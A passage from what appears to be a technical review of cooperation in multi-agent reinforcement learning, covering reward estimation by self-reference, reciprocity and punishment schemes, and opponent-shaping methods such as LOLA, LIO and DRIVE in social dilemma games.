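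In Escape Room, agents reached the best possible total of 17 without seeing one another's rewards. An agent that has gone through the open door has learned that this is worth 10, so it can recognise the benefit to a co-player who does the same. Prosocial agents that included estimates of others' rewards in their own reward, but had no look-ahead, scored zero because they rarely reached an open door and so never learned its value.

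In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards earned more than those that saw the true rewards, but only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the look-ahead doubled the group's return, so without it these agents would have earned about 700, less than the 964 earned with true rewards.

With seven agents, though, those using estimates without the look-ahead earned 1,069, while those using true rewards earned only 345. The estimates closely matched the true rewards, so they are unlikely to have been better. The penalty for being ahead may explain some of the difference, since it was tuned to 0.1 for the agents with estimates and 0.03 for those with true rewards.

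The inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead and estimates of others' rewards also shared the work well. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 89% in the group with a prosocial preference in the update.

In Harvest, agents clearly produced more when they had others' true rewards than when they estimated them. Estimation was hardest there because the reward model used image features that the policy had learned for choosing actions, and the fines of 50 dominated the reward model's training. However, one agent in the prosocial group with true rewards collected about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

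Some of the gain from estimates in Harvest may come from rescaling an agent's own reward rather than from accounting for others' rewards. Agents that ignored their co-players and only rescaled their own reward earned 302, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents and 416 for prosocial agents with estimates. The lowest-earning agent in the rescaling group earned 31, more than the lowest-earning agent in any other group in the table.

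In Escape Room, agents cannot earn equal rewards within one episode because three must lose 1 at the lever while two gain 10. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave agents a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that had been ahead received less reward for further gains. With inequity aversion, the group's return fell from 17 to 13.1, but the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1.

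The lost reward was mostly due to poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, apparently independently of the others. Exactly three of five agents then pull it with probability

$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$$

which matches the observed share. The ledger showed who had paid before, but agents still had no way to agree on who should pay next.

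### When agents see only part of the map

The prosocial preference in the policy update still worked with a 15 × 15 window. Prosocial agents using estimated rewards earned about 1,280 in Cleanup and 646 in Harvest, where selfish agents earned 187. Those using true rewards earned about 1,900 in Cleanup, but the poorest agent in the group again earned nothing. Memory raised returns in Cleanup to 1,725 with estimated rewards and 2,196 with true rewards.

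Agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead earned no reward in Cleanup, even though their reward estimates were accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused this failure. Removing it raised the return to 111, while adding it to agents that saw the true rewards reduced their return from 573 to zero. An agent's value function may be unreliable for the part of the map in a co-player's window, so the agent may respond to a lead that doesn't exist.

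Even here, agents received each co-player's observations during training, including parts of the map outside their own view. An outside observer would not have this information. Kong and colleagues address this problem with a network that converts an agent's own view into a simulated view from the co-player's position. A self-referenced agent could use a similar method, but its reward estimates would depend on how well it guessed what the co-player sees.

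### When others want something different

Self-reference recovers a co-player's reward only if the same events are worth the same to both agents. The co-player's observations must also show the rewarding event, and the agent must have experienced something similar. Mohamed and colleagues' games meet the first condition. For example, every apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it.

Another experiment used a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2. The poorest agent still earned more with estimated rewards than with true ones, both under the prosocial preference (101 against 1) and under inequity aversion (224 against 117). But even agents that saw the true rewards didn't respond to the difference in values. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned roughly twice the return. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a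 wrong assumption about others' values does.

In the Coin Game, which Mohamed and colleagues didn't test, the assumption could reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose A owns the red coins, B owns the blue ones, and both see the coins in their actual colours. A learns that it loses 2 when the other player takes a red coin and nothing when the other player takes a blue one. It then applies this model to B's observations. The model predicts that B loses nothing when A steals a blue coin and loses 2 when A takes its own red coin.

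If A values B's reward as much as its own, stealing seems to be worth 1 and taking its own coin 1 − 2 = −1. A therefore learns to steal because it takes B's estimated reward into account. If the game instead labelled coins as "mine" and "the other player's", the same model would be right in both cases. Self-reference can therefore depend on the designer already knowing which things play the same role for different agents.

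Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had already discussed when this kind of projection is reasonable. Their agent imagines swapping places with another and uses its own Q-function to value the result. In one test, a robot and a cat shared a room and could harm each other. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's imagined situation harmed it less but took longer to learn to survive. Bussmann and colleagues argue that this judgement transfers well for physical harm, which is bad for many kinds of agents. Judgements about tastes and task rewards transfer less well, since a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat would not.

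### Learning from behaviour what others want

An agent could instead infer what a co-player values from the co-player's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) points out that this method usually needs records that clearly identify the other agent and match that agent's observations to its actions.

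*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) combines inference with self-reference. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and another agent collects red ones. A network makes small changes to the other agent's view so that the learner, given the changed view, would choose the same action as the other agent. For example, the network may learn to turn red pellets green. The learner then values the changed view with its own Q-function. This could correct the colour mistake in the Coin Game, provided the co-player's movements show which coins it prefers.

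In small games, Senadeera and colleagues' agents were more willing than selfish agents to open a door for another agent and less likely to harm it. The rewards they inferred were also more consistent across layouts than those from an earlier method based on inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred values come from the learner's own Q-function, so they stay on a scale similar to its own rewards. This makes the two easier to combine but doesn't show that both agents care equally about their pellets. The other agents had fixed policies, whereas co-players in a social dilemma are usually still learning.

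Behaviour is harder to interpret when agents may care about one another. A player that leaves an apple may not want it, or may be saving it for someone else. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies this problem in a model where each agent adds a weighted average of the others' rewards to its own. Even if an observer knows the weights, watching one group generally leaves several possible explanations for its behaviour. Under certain conditions, watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups reveals its altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant.

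They tested this in a simulated kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. An AI partner then replaced one chef, using the inferred rewards and a chosen level of altruism. When an earlier method inferred the rewards from a single pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse. With their method and data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost as if it had the true rewards. An altruistic agent can therefore still harm others if it infers their rewards incorrectly.

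When evidence about others' values is limited, an agent can also hedge by considering several possibilities, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do. Mohamed and colleagues suggest starting with the agent's own reward model and correcting it from co-players' behaviour. The two sources could complement each other, because an agent can use its own reward model to assess an outcome even if the co-player reached it by mistake, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents act nearly optimally. Early in training, co-players often act at random, so their choices reveal little about their preferences and the agent would have to rely mainly on its own values.

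## Returning help for help and harm for harm

An agent that cares about others' rewards however they behave is easy for selfish co-players to exploit. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to inequity aversion, artificial empathy and similar preferences, which limit the harm an agent does but give it no hold over less considerate co-players. (Hughes and colleagues' envious agents in Harvest are a partial exception, because they fined agents that got ahead.)

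The problem is worse when co-players are still learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish agent from scratch in the Coin Game against partners with fixed policies. When the partner always cooperated, stealing had no consequences, and the agent learned to take coins of both colours.

The usual reply is to make cooperation conditional. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known such rule, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round. If the partner goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 in that round, for a total of 5 over two rounds instead of 6. If it keeps defecting, it gets 1 per round instead of 3. So a partner that gives enough weight to later rounds does best to cooperate.

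### Tit-for-tat when there is no move to copy

In the Coin Game, "cooperate" is not an action an agent can copy, since moving left may be a theft in one position and harmless in another. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat therefore judges a co-player by what it gains from its actions:

1. Before the game, the agent trains two policies, a selfish one on its own reward and a cooperative one on both players' total.
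2. During the game, it compares each of the co-player's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done. If they differ, it simulates play after both actions and estimates how much the co-player gained by deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for k steps, with k long enough to cost the co-player more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

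For example, if each player earns 0.1 more per step from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, the punishment for stealing a coin worth 1 must last more than ten steps to outweigh the gain.

The table compares this rule with fixed policies in the Coin Game. The last column shows how much more a partner earned by cooperating with the agent than by behaving selfishly.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish agent, compared with what a selfish agent gets | Partner's gain from cooperating |
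|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat version | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the tit-for-tat version made cooperation the more rewarding choice for its co-player. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish agent with it as the fixed partner, the agent learned to cooperate and both players received higher rewards. But the method requires a simulator, access to the co-player's rewards, and a cooperative policy worked out in advance.

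### Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues train agents called *Reciprocators*, which learn to reciprocate while their co-players are also learning. They need no cooperative policy in advance. A Reciprocator measures each action's *value influence* on the other player, a counterfactual effect with the average as its baseline, which Zhou and colleagues adapted from Wang and colleagues' value of interaction:

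$$VI_{i\to j} = Q_j(s, a_i, a_j) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q_j(s, a', a_j)$$

The Reciprocator, written rc, keeps a running balance of the co-player's influence on it minus its own influence on the co-player:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + VI_{i\to rc} - VI_{rc\to i}$$

Its intrinsic reward is the previous balance multiplied by its current influence on the co-player:

$$r^{R}_t = B_{t-1}\cdot VI_{rc\to i}$$

The product is positive when the two numbers have the same sign, so the agent is rewarded for helping a co-player that has helped it or harming one that has harmed it. Training adds this product, multiplied by a weight, to the extrinsic reward.

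Suppose that either player in the Coin Game, standing beside the other's coin, would steal it half the time. A theft costs the victim 2, so the average loss is 1 and the influence of a theft is −2 − (−1) = −1. Ignoring any later effects, a balance that starts at 0 might develop like this:

| Step | What happens | Co-player's influence | Reciprocator's influence | Reciprocal reward | New balance |
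|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Co-player steals | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Reciprocator steals back | 0 | −1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Reciprocator steals again | 0 | −1 | 0 × (−1) = 0 | 1 |

The Reciprocator's first retaliation, at step 2, earns a bonus and returns the balance to zero. Its second theft puts it in debt, so a third would bring a reciprocal reward of −1, which, at a weight of 1, would cancel the point for the coin. If it had spared the coin at step 2, its influence would have been +1, its reciprocal reward would have been −1, and the balance would have fallen to −2.

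With an average baseline, a co-player that steals at every opportunity adds nothing to its debt, because the expected loss is already 2 and each theft therefore has an influence of zero. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by estimating the baseline from several past episodes, so that a co-player cannot shift it at once. A thief that never changes would still stop building up debt once the baseline fully reflected its thefts.

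The tests used two games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned from exact expected returns, where lasting cooperation earns about −1 and lasting defection about −2. Two of the opponents, LOLA and MFOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), take account of how the other player learns, and MFOS learns over many complete training runs.

| Co-player | Reciprocator earns | Co-player earns | A selfish learner in the Reciprocator's place earns |
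|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

MFOS exploited the selfish learner heavily but got only a small advantage over the Reciprocator.

When agents learned from sampled games instead, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute the cycles to the baseline. Once the selfish learner cooperated predictably, its help no longer counted as influence, so the reciprocal reward shrank and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. This exploitation put the Reciprocator in debt, which eventually pushed it back towards cooperation.

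The other game was the Coin Game, where harm is immediate. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator took a much larger share of its own coins than one paired with MFOS, and both players earned a positive reward. The learner still collected about as many coins in total, so its preference had changed. MFOS instead limited its opponent by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators together earned about 8 per episode of 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent's policy.

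These results support reciprocity where harm is quick and easy to see. Zhou and colleagues did not test games with delayed harm, such as Cleanup or Harvest. They also note that the Coin Game is a weak test of memory because the board often shows what a player has just done. Their agents see the whole state and everyone's rewards, and the researchers set the weight on reciprocity by hand (5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in the Coin Game).

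### Scoring actions from the other side

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* removes the need to see others' rewards. Each agent learns a Q-function Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) from its own rewards, where a_i is its own action and a_j the co-player's. A separate network uses the co-player's past behaviour to predict its response, â_j, to each action the agent might take. The agent then scores the action from its own position and again with the roles swapped:

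$$Q_i^{C} = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha^{C}\,Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i)$$

$$Q_i^{D} = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) - \alpha^{D}\,Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i)$$

The last term is what the agent would expect to receive if it and the co-player had swapped moves. Adding this term trains a cooperative policy, and subtracting it trains a hostile one. An agent with the hostile policy goes beyond selfishness, giving up some of its own reward to lower the co-player's.

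The researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma pays 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. With both weights at 1 and only one round to consider, the scores are:

| Agent's action | Co-player's action | Own position | Roles swapped | Cooperative score | Hostile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
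| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative policy prefers to cooperate whatever the co-player does, so on its own it is as exploitable as any other unconditional cooperator. The agent needs a rule for switching between policies. At each step it calculates how much worse the co-player's action was than it would expect from its own cooperative policy in the co-player's place, and adds the shortfall to a total that cannot fall below zero:

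$$\delta_t = \sum_{a'} \pi_i^{C}(a' \mid s)\,Q_i^{C}(s, a_i, a') - Q_i^{C}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t)$$

When G passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets G to zero and returns to cooperation. In the example, each defection against a cooperating agent adds 3 to G, so with a threshold of 5 the agent would tolerate one defection and punish the second.

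The researchers first paired agents with copies of themselves, using only the cooperative policy. These pairs reached the best total in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the *Traveler's Dilemma*. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2, so each is tempted to undercut the other. The pairs did equally well when the two players had different payoffs in the same general order. QMIX, a method trained on the players' total reward, did not reach the best total in any of the three games.

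They then paired the agent with a selfish learner trained with PPO. The first two columns give results for the cooperative policy alone, and the rest give the pair's total.

| Game | Cooperative agent | Its selfish partner | Total of two selfish learners | Total with switching, trained beforehand | Total with switching, learned during play | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
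| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

This is good evidence that the threat matters. The selfish partner exploited the agent that always cooperated, but when the agent could switch, the partner learned to cooperate almost completely in the first two games.

Switching was less useful in the fourth game, *CleanUp-Lite*, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid where agents can zap each other out of action for five rounds. The cooperative policy again did best when paired with itself. When paired with a PPO learner, the cooperative policy and its partner earned a total of 18, compared with 16 for the switching agent and its partner and 14 for two PPO learners. The switching agent's partner cleaned more, but the agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the cooperative version. A zapped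 partner cannot clean, so punishment leaves both players with fewer apples. The totals varied by up to 5 between runs, so this ranking is tentative.

The formula may also suit this game less well because, as written, it swaps the players' actions but not their positions. An agent in the orchard therefore estimates what the co-player's cleaning action would be worth to an agent in the orchard. This makes no difference in a payoff table, but on a map it can give a poor estimate of how well the co-player is doing at the river.

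The method covers only two players, and extending it to larger groups remains future work. With one co-player, an agent can identify who defected and direct its punishment at that player.

### Matching a leader and paying helpers

Some methods reciprocate in larger groups. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train selfish *innovators* alongside *imitators*, which try to be as helpful or harmful as the innovator. An imitator learns from its own rewards how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers its expected return. It adds up these effects, with older ones fading, to get a niceness score N. It then applies the same network to its own behaviour and receives the intrinsic reward

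$$-\big(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\big)^2$$

An innovator that behaves badly soon has imitators behaving badly around it, which lowers its own reward.

Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. These groups earned much more than groups of selfish agents in Cleanup, and somewhat more in Harvest. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator set off to clean and several imitators followed. When they then trained copies of the innovator together without imitators, cleaning and rewards quickly fell, evidently because the innovators had learned to cooperate only while it increased their own rewards.

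The imitators did better than selfish agents in the Coin Game too, but worse than Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents. Eccles and colleagues suggest that switching between two distinct policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal than gradual matching. Their method requires players with symmetrical roles. In the Coin Game, they had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view so that they could use one network to evaluate both players.

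Kong and colleagues' gift-giving method, LASE, rewards help without punishing harm. At each step, an agent gives co-player j this share of its own reward:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(o_i, \mathbf a) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi_j(a')\,Q_i(o_i, \mathbf a_{-j}, a')}{(N-1)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})}$$

The numerator is the co-player's estimated effect on the giver, and π̂_j is the co-player's predicted policy. Q_max and Q_min are the giver's expected returns when the co-player takes the actions that are best and worst for the giver. If the result is negative, the giver gives nothing.

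Suppose one of four agents expects a return of 10 if a co-player cleans and 4 if it doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. If the co-player cleans, its effect is 10 − 7 = 3, so it receives 3/(3 × 6), or a sixth, of the agent's reward at that step. If the agent had been 90% sure that the co-player would clean, the share would have been only a thirtieth. Reliable help earns smaller gifts than surprising help, for the same reason that a Reciprocator stops responding to predictable behaviour. This may be why pairs of these agents cooperated only about 93% of the time in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Cleanup test with fixed co-players, the agent still gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only collected apples.

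The gifts also spread rewards more evenly. In one run with four LASE agents in Cleanup, a single agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but the other three sent it most of their gifts. Equality was about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. On a larger Cleanup map with eight players, LASE groups earned 57, inequity-averse groups 21 and selfish groups almost nothing.

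The weakness is that a thief has little to fear. It loses future gifts, which may be worth less than what it steals.

### Retaliating by mistake

A single mistake can end mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. If one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round while the first goes back to cooperating, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each receives payoffs of 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

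The danger of punishing a cooperator by mistake is greater with learned policies, because two agents can both cooperate without making the same moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a "grim" agent that switched permanently to its selfish policy the first time its co-player departed from the expected cooperative action. Two grim agents scored 2 each in the Coin Game, the same as two selfish ones. The tit-for-tat version scored 63 because it retaliates only when the co-player's total gain from such departures passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces mistaken punishment but lets a careful defector take more.

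A threshold alone does not prevent occasional mistakes from adding up to a punishment. In Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, if the agent's cooperative policy always cooperates, a co-player's cooperation leaves G unchanged, so two accidental defections far apart can trigger the same punishment as two deliberate ones in a row. If the policy instead cooperates with probability below 1, it sets a lower standard for the co-player, and each cooperative move reduces G slightly.

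Judging a co-player by results is simpler but depends on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents cooperate as long as their average reward stays above

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

where ρ_CC is the average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is the average when only the agent cooperates, and α sets how lenient it is. A co-player that has fallen out of favour can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

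They tested this in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Against a selfish player, the agent did 4.6 points worse than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator did 18.4 worse. They then changed the penalty to a 10% chance of losing 20, which has the same average. After a selfish player had scored five times, there was now a 59% chance that the other player had lost nothing. The agent did 12.2 points worse than a selfish agent would have, and its partners earned more by defecting than by cooperating. The version that judges actions by their expected effects did only 3.1 worse, but it needed much more computation.

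### Finding the culprit in a group

Suppose an agent in Cleanup finds fewer apples because one of its four co-players has stopped cleaning. It can't tell which one from its own reward. Even if it knows, its natural response is to stop cleaning too, which punishes three cooperators along with the defector, and those three may then stop cleaning as well.

Keeping a separate balance for each co-player doesn't solve this. A Reciprocator might have a balance of +1 towards one co-player and −1 towards another. If cleaning raises both their returns by 1 and the Reciprocator adds up its reciprocal rewards, it gets 1 − 1 = 0, so reciprocity gives it no reason to clean or to stop.

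Targeted fines avoid the collateral damage if the agent fines the right player. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) give each agent a network that learns which of a co-player's actions would reduce the agent's reward most. The agent fines a co-player in proportion to how harmful the network rates the action, and does so less often if earlier fines didn't change the co-player's behaviour. With this method, groups reached high total rewards in four games with up to 12 players. The fines were useful only when agents could recognise harm. When an untrained network replaced the trained one, the total reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in the 12-player game.

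This evidence is limited because the fines are built into the game, and the researchers set them high enough to cancel the gain from defecting. The network could also miss harm that arrives much later, as when someone strips a patch in Harvest, because it learns from the agent's reward at the same step.

Attribution becomes harder still when agents respond to reputation. If A helps B, B may praise A, and C may then help A without having met it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of tracing such chains the *influence attribution problem*. In the paper's giving game, standard learners ended up acting the same way toward every recipient. An agent that traced its influence through learned models of the others reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, though the others followed fixed rules.

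### Whose interests the pressure serves

A Reciprocator tries to change what other agents do, and it measures help and harm by its own return. When another agent treats a third party badly, the Reciprocator has no reason to retaliate unless its own return also falls. Two Reciprocators could in principle leave apples for each other while stripping patches that everyone else depends on.

Because a Reciprocator judges a co-player's help using the average as a baseline, it can also have a reason to harm a co-player for being less generous than usual. It would not distinguish a player that has become unable to help from one that refuses.

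Punishment can also push players away from safe choices. In Tang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, hunting hares earns a smaller reward than a successful stag hunt but doesn't depend on anyone else. Agents fined one another for hunting hares, and the group learned to hunt stags together. That raised everyone's reward in this game because their partners joined the hunt. But a player with good reason to doubt its partners would face the same fine for choosing the hare.

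An agent can also exploit a co-player that responds to its actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a co-player that adapts during play learned to extort unfair cooperation from it.

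## Effects that work through what others learn

In Escape Room, an agent can give its co-player reward for pulling the lever, but this works only once the co-player has learned from it. Within a single episode, the agent therefore gives away reward and gets nothing back. The effect of punishment is delayed in the same way. To evaluate either one, the agent has to predict how its current behaviour will change its co-player's policy later, which researchers call *opponent shaping*.

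The idea goes back to Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a 2018 method in which an agent predicts its co-player's next learning update and adjusts its own policy so that the update benefits it. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat in repeated games, and agents trained with a later method, MFOS, found extortion strategies.

### Learning what to pay

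LOLA agents influence others through their moves in the game. Yang and colleagues gave agents a separate channel for it in a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Besides its policy, each agent has an *incentive function*, a network that sees the agent's own observation and everyone else's actions and sets a gift for each co-player, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

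1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its extrinsic reward plus any gifts.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this total, as an ordinary learner would.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a charge for the gifts it made in the first.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. If η_i stands for the settings of agent i's incentive function, θ̂_j for co-player j's policy after its update, and J_i for agent i's extrinsic return in the second episode, then

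$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

The first factor measures how a slightly different gift would have changed what the co-player learned. The second measures how that change would affect the giver's return.

Computing the first factor requires information about how the co-player learns. In the main version, the training program gives the giver the co-player's actual update. In a decentralised version, the giver fits a model of the co-player's policy to the co-player's observed actions and simulates the update, but it still needs the co-player's observations and rewards.

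A Prisoner's Dilemma shows where the gifts settle. Yang and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Cooperating costs the co-player 1 whatever the other player does. If the agent pays g_C for cooperation and g_D for defection, the co-player's probability of cooperating therefore changes in proportion to

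$$g_C - g_D - 1$$

The agent gains 2 when the co-player cooperates instead of defecting, whatever the agent does. Each update therefore raises g_C and lowers g_D. Once g_C exceeds g_D by more than 1, the co-player starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation.

Both the proof and the matching experiment leave out the penalty for giving. That may not matter in this game, because a gift slightly above 1 brings the giver something worth 2. But elsewhere, a penalty that was too high drove gifts to zero before the agents had learned what gifts could achieve. In Cleanup, the researchers penalized the giver by only 0.0001 per unit given.

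### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues ran each Escape Room experiment 20 times. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three came close to 8. The agents that ended up at the lever had received gifts for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly.

Other agents could give rewards as an ordinary action, losing the same amount themselves. Standard learners with this option and LOLA agents both solved the game in some runs and failed in others. This supports the argument that an ordinary learner struggles to connect a gift with a benefit that arrives episodes later. In a two-player version where only one agent could use the door, Yang and colleagues also tried measuring a gift's effect without waiting for the co-player to update. The giver then earned less and gave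 away more reward than it needed to.

The Cleanup experiments trained pairs of agents on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 maps, with five runs each. LIO pairs collected many more apples than selfish or inequity-averse pairs and approached the total of a pair trained centrally on its joint reward. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

The researchers tested one harvester's incentive function on scripted partners at several points in training. For much of training, it gave much more reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Later it began rewarding misses as well, probably because the harvester's real partner had stopped missing and the network had lost the distinction. A learned incentive can therefore become less accurate after the partner has learned the behavior it rewards. In Escape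 Room, the agents kept exploring, which kept the rewards they gave accurate.

### When the size of rewards changes

A gift large enough to induce cooperation may become too small if the game's rewards grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested LIO and other methods while rescaling every agent's rewards during training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they capped LIO's gifts at 3. One of their schedules gradually raised rewards to five times their original size, so by the end the co-player gave up 5 in reward by cooperating, more than the largest permitted gift.

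LIO's cooperation fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player Coin Game and a 12-player version of Harvest, but held up in a four-player Coin Game. The cap on gifts can explain only part of the drop, because another schedule shrank rewards to about 2% of their original size, and even a tiny gift should have been enough at that scale. Gifts learned at the original scale may have outweighed the game's own rewards.

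Altmann and colleagues' alternative, DRIVE, replaces learned gifts with reward differences:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it received.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far minus the reported reward.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

Suppose an agent keeps exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. It reports 0, and its victim, which has averaged −3, replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The exploiter's training reward becomes −3 and the victim's becomes 0, which swaps their payoffs and makes cooperation better for both. If every reward doubles, the differences also double, so the method needs no adjustment.

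The deterrent is weaker for a first offence. After a long period of mutual cooperation, the victim's average is about −1, so the exploiter ends up with about −1, the same as it would have received for cooperating.

Over 20 runs of each experiment, three of the four reward schedules barely affected DRIVE. The fourth made rewards rise and fall, and cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero, then recovered. With constant rewards, agents trained with DRIVE or a simpler method that uses fixed-size gifts cooperated most in the larger games. The simpler method did slightly better than DRIVE in Harvest but performed badly under most of the changing schedules.

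DRIVE depends on honest reports, which a self-interested agent has little reason to give. An exploiter that stays silent avoids the penalty. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent also loses the benefits of the exchange, but in their worked example the silent agent keeps the full payoff for defecting. DRIVE also doesn't estimate what others will learn. The designer imposes it as a rule on everyone, which makes it closer to inequity aversion than to LIO.

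### Cooperation without a built-in model of others' learning

LOLA and LIO both calculate a co-player's learning update. MFOS avoids this by training over many of the co-player's updates, but it needs a slow learner to shape a fast one. In February 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reported that agents can learn to cooperate without calculating co-players' updates or being split into slow and fast learners, provided they train against sufficiently varied co-players.

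The agents are *sequence models*, networks that read the whole history of an episode before each action. This lets them adapt to a co-player during the episode without changing their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Each episode was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

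Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed player. The fixed player's strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced.

In experiments with ten random seeds, learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested. One was A2C, a standard method. The other trained a network to predict how the game would continue and favoured actions that led to higher predicted rewards over the next 15 rounds.

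Either of two changes to the training eliminated this cooperation. Agents that trained only against other learning agents ended in mutual defection. So did agents that trained against the varied co-players but were told whom they were facing, including a fixed player's five probabilities, apparently because they no longer had to work out during play how their co-player behaved.

The researchers' explanation relies on extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation pay for the co-player but keeps most of the gain. A fixed rule that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012 shows how this works in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

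| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the co-player defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

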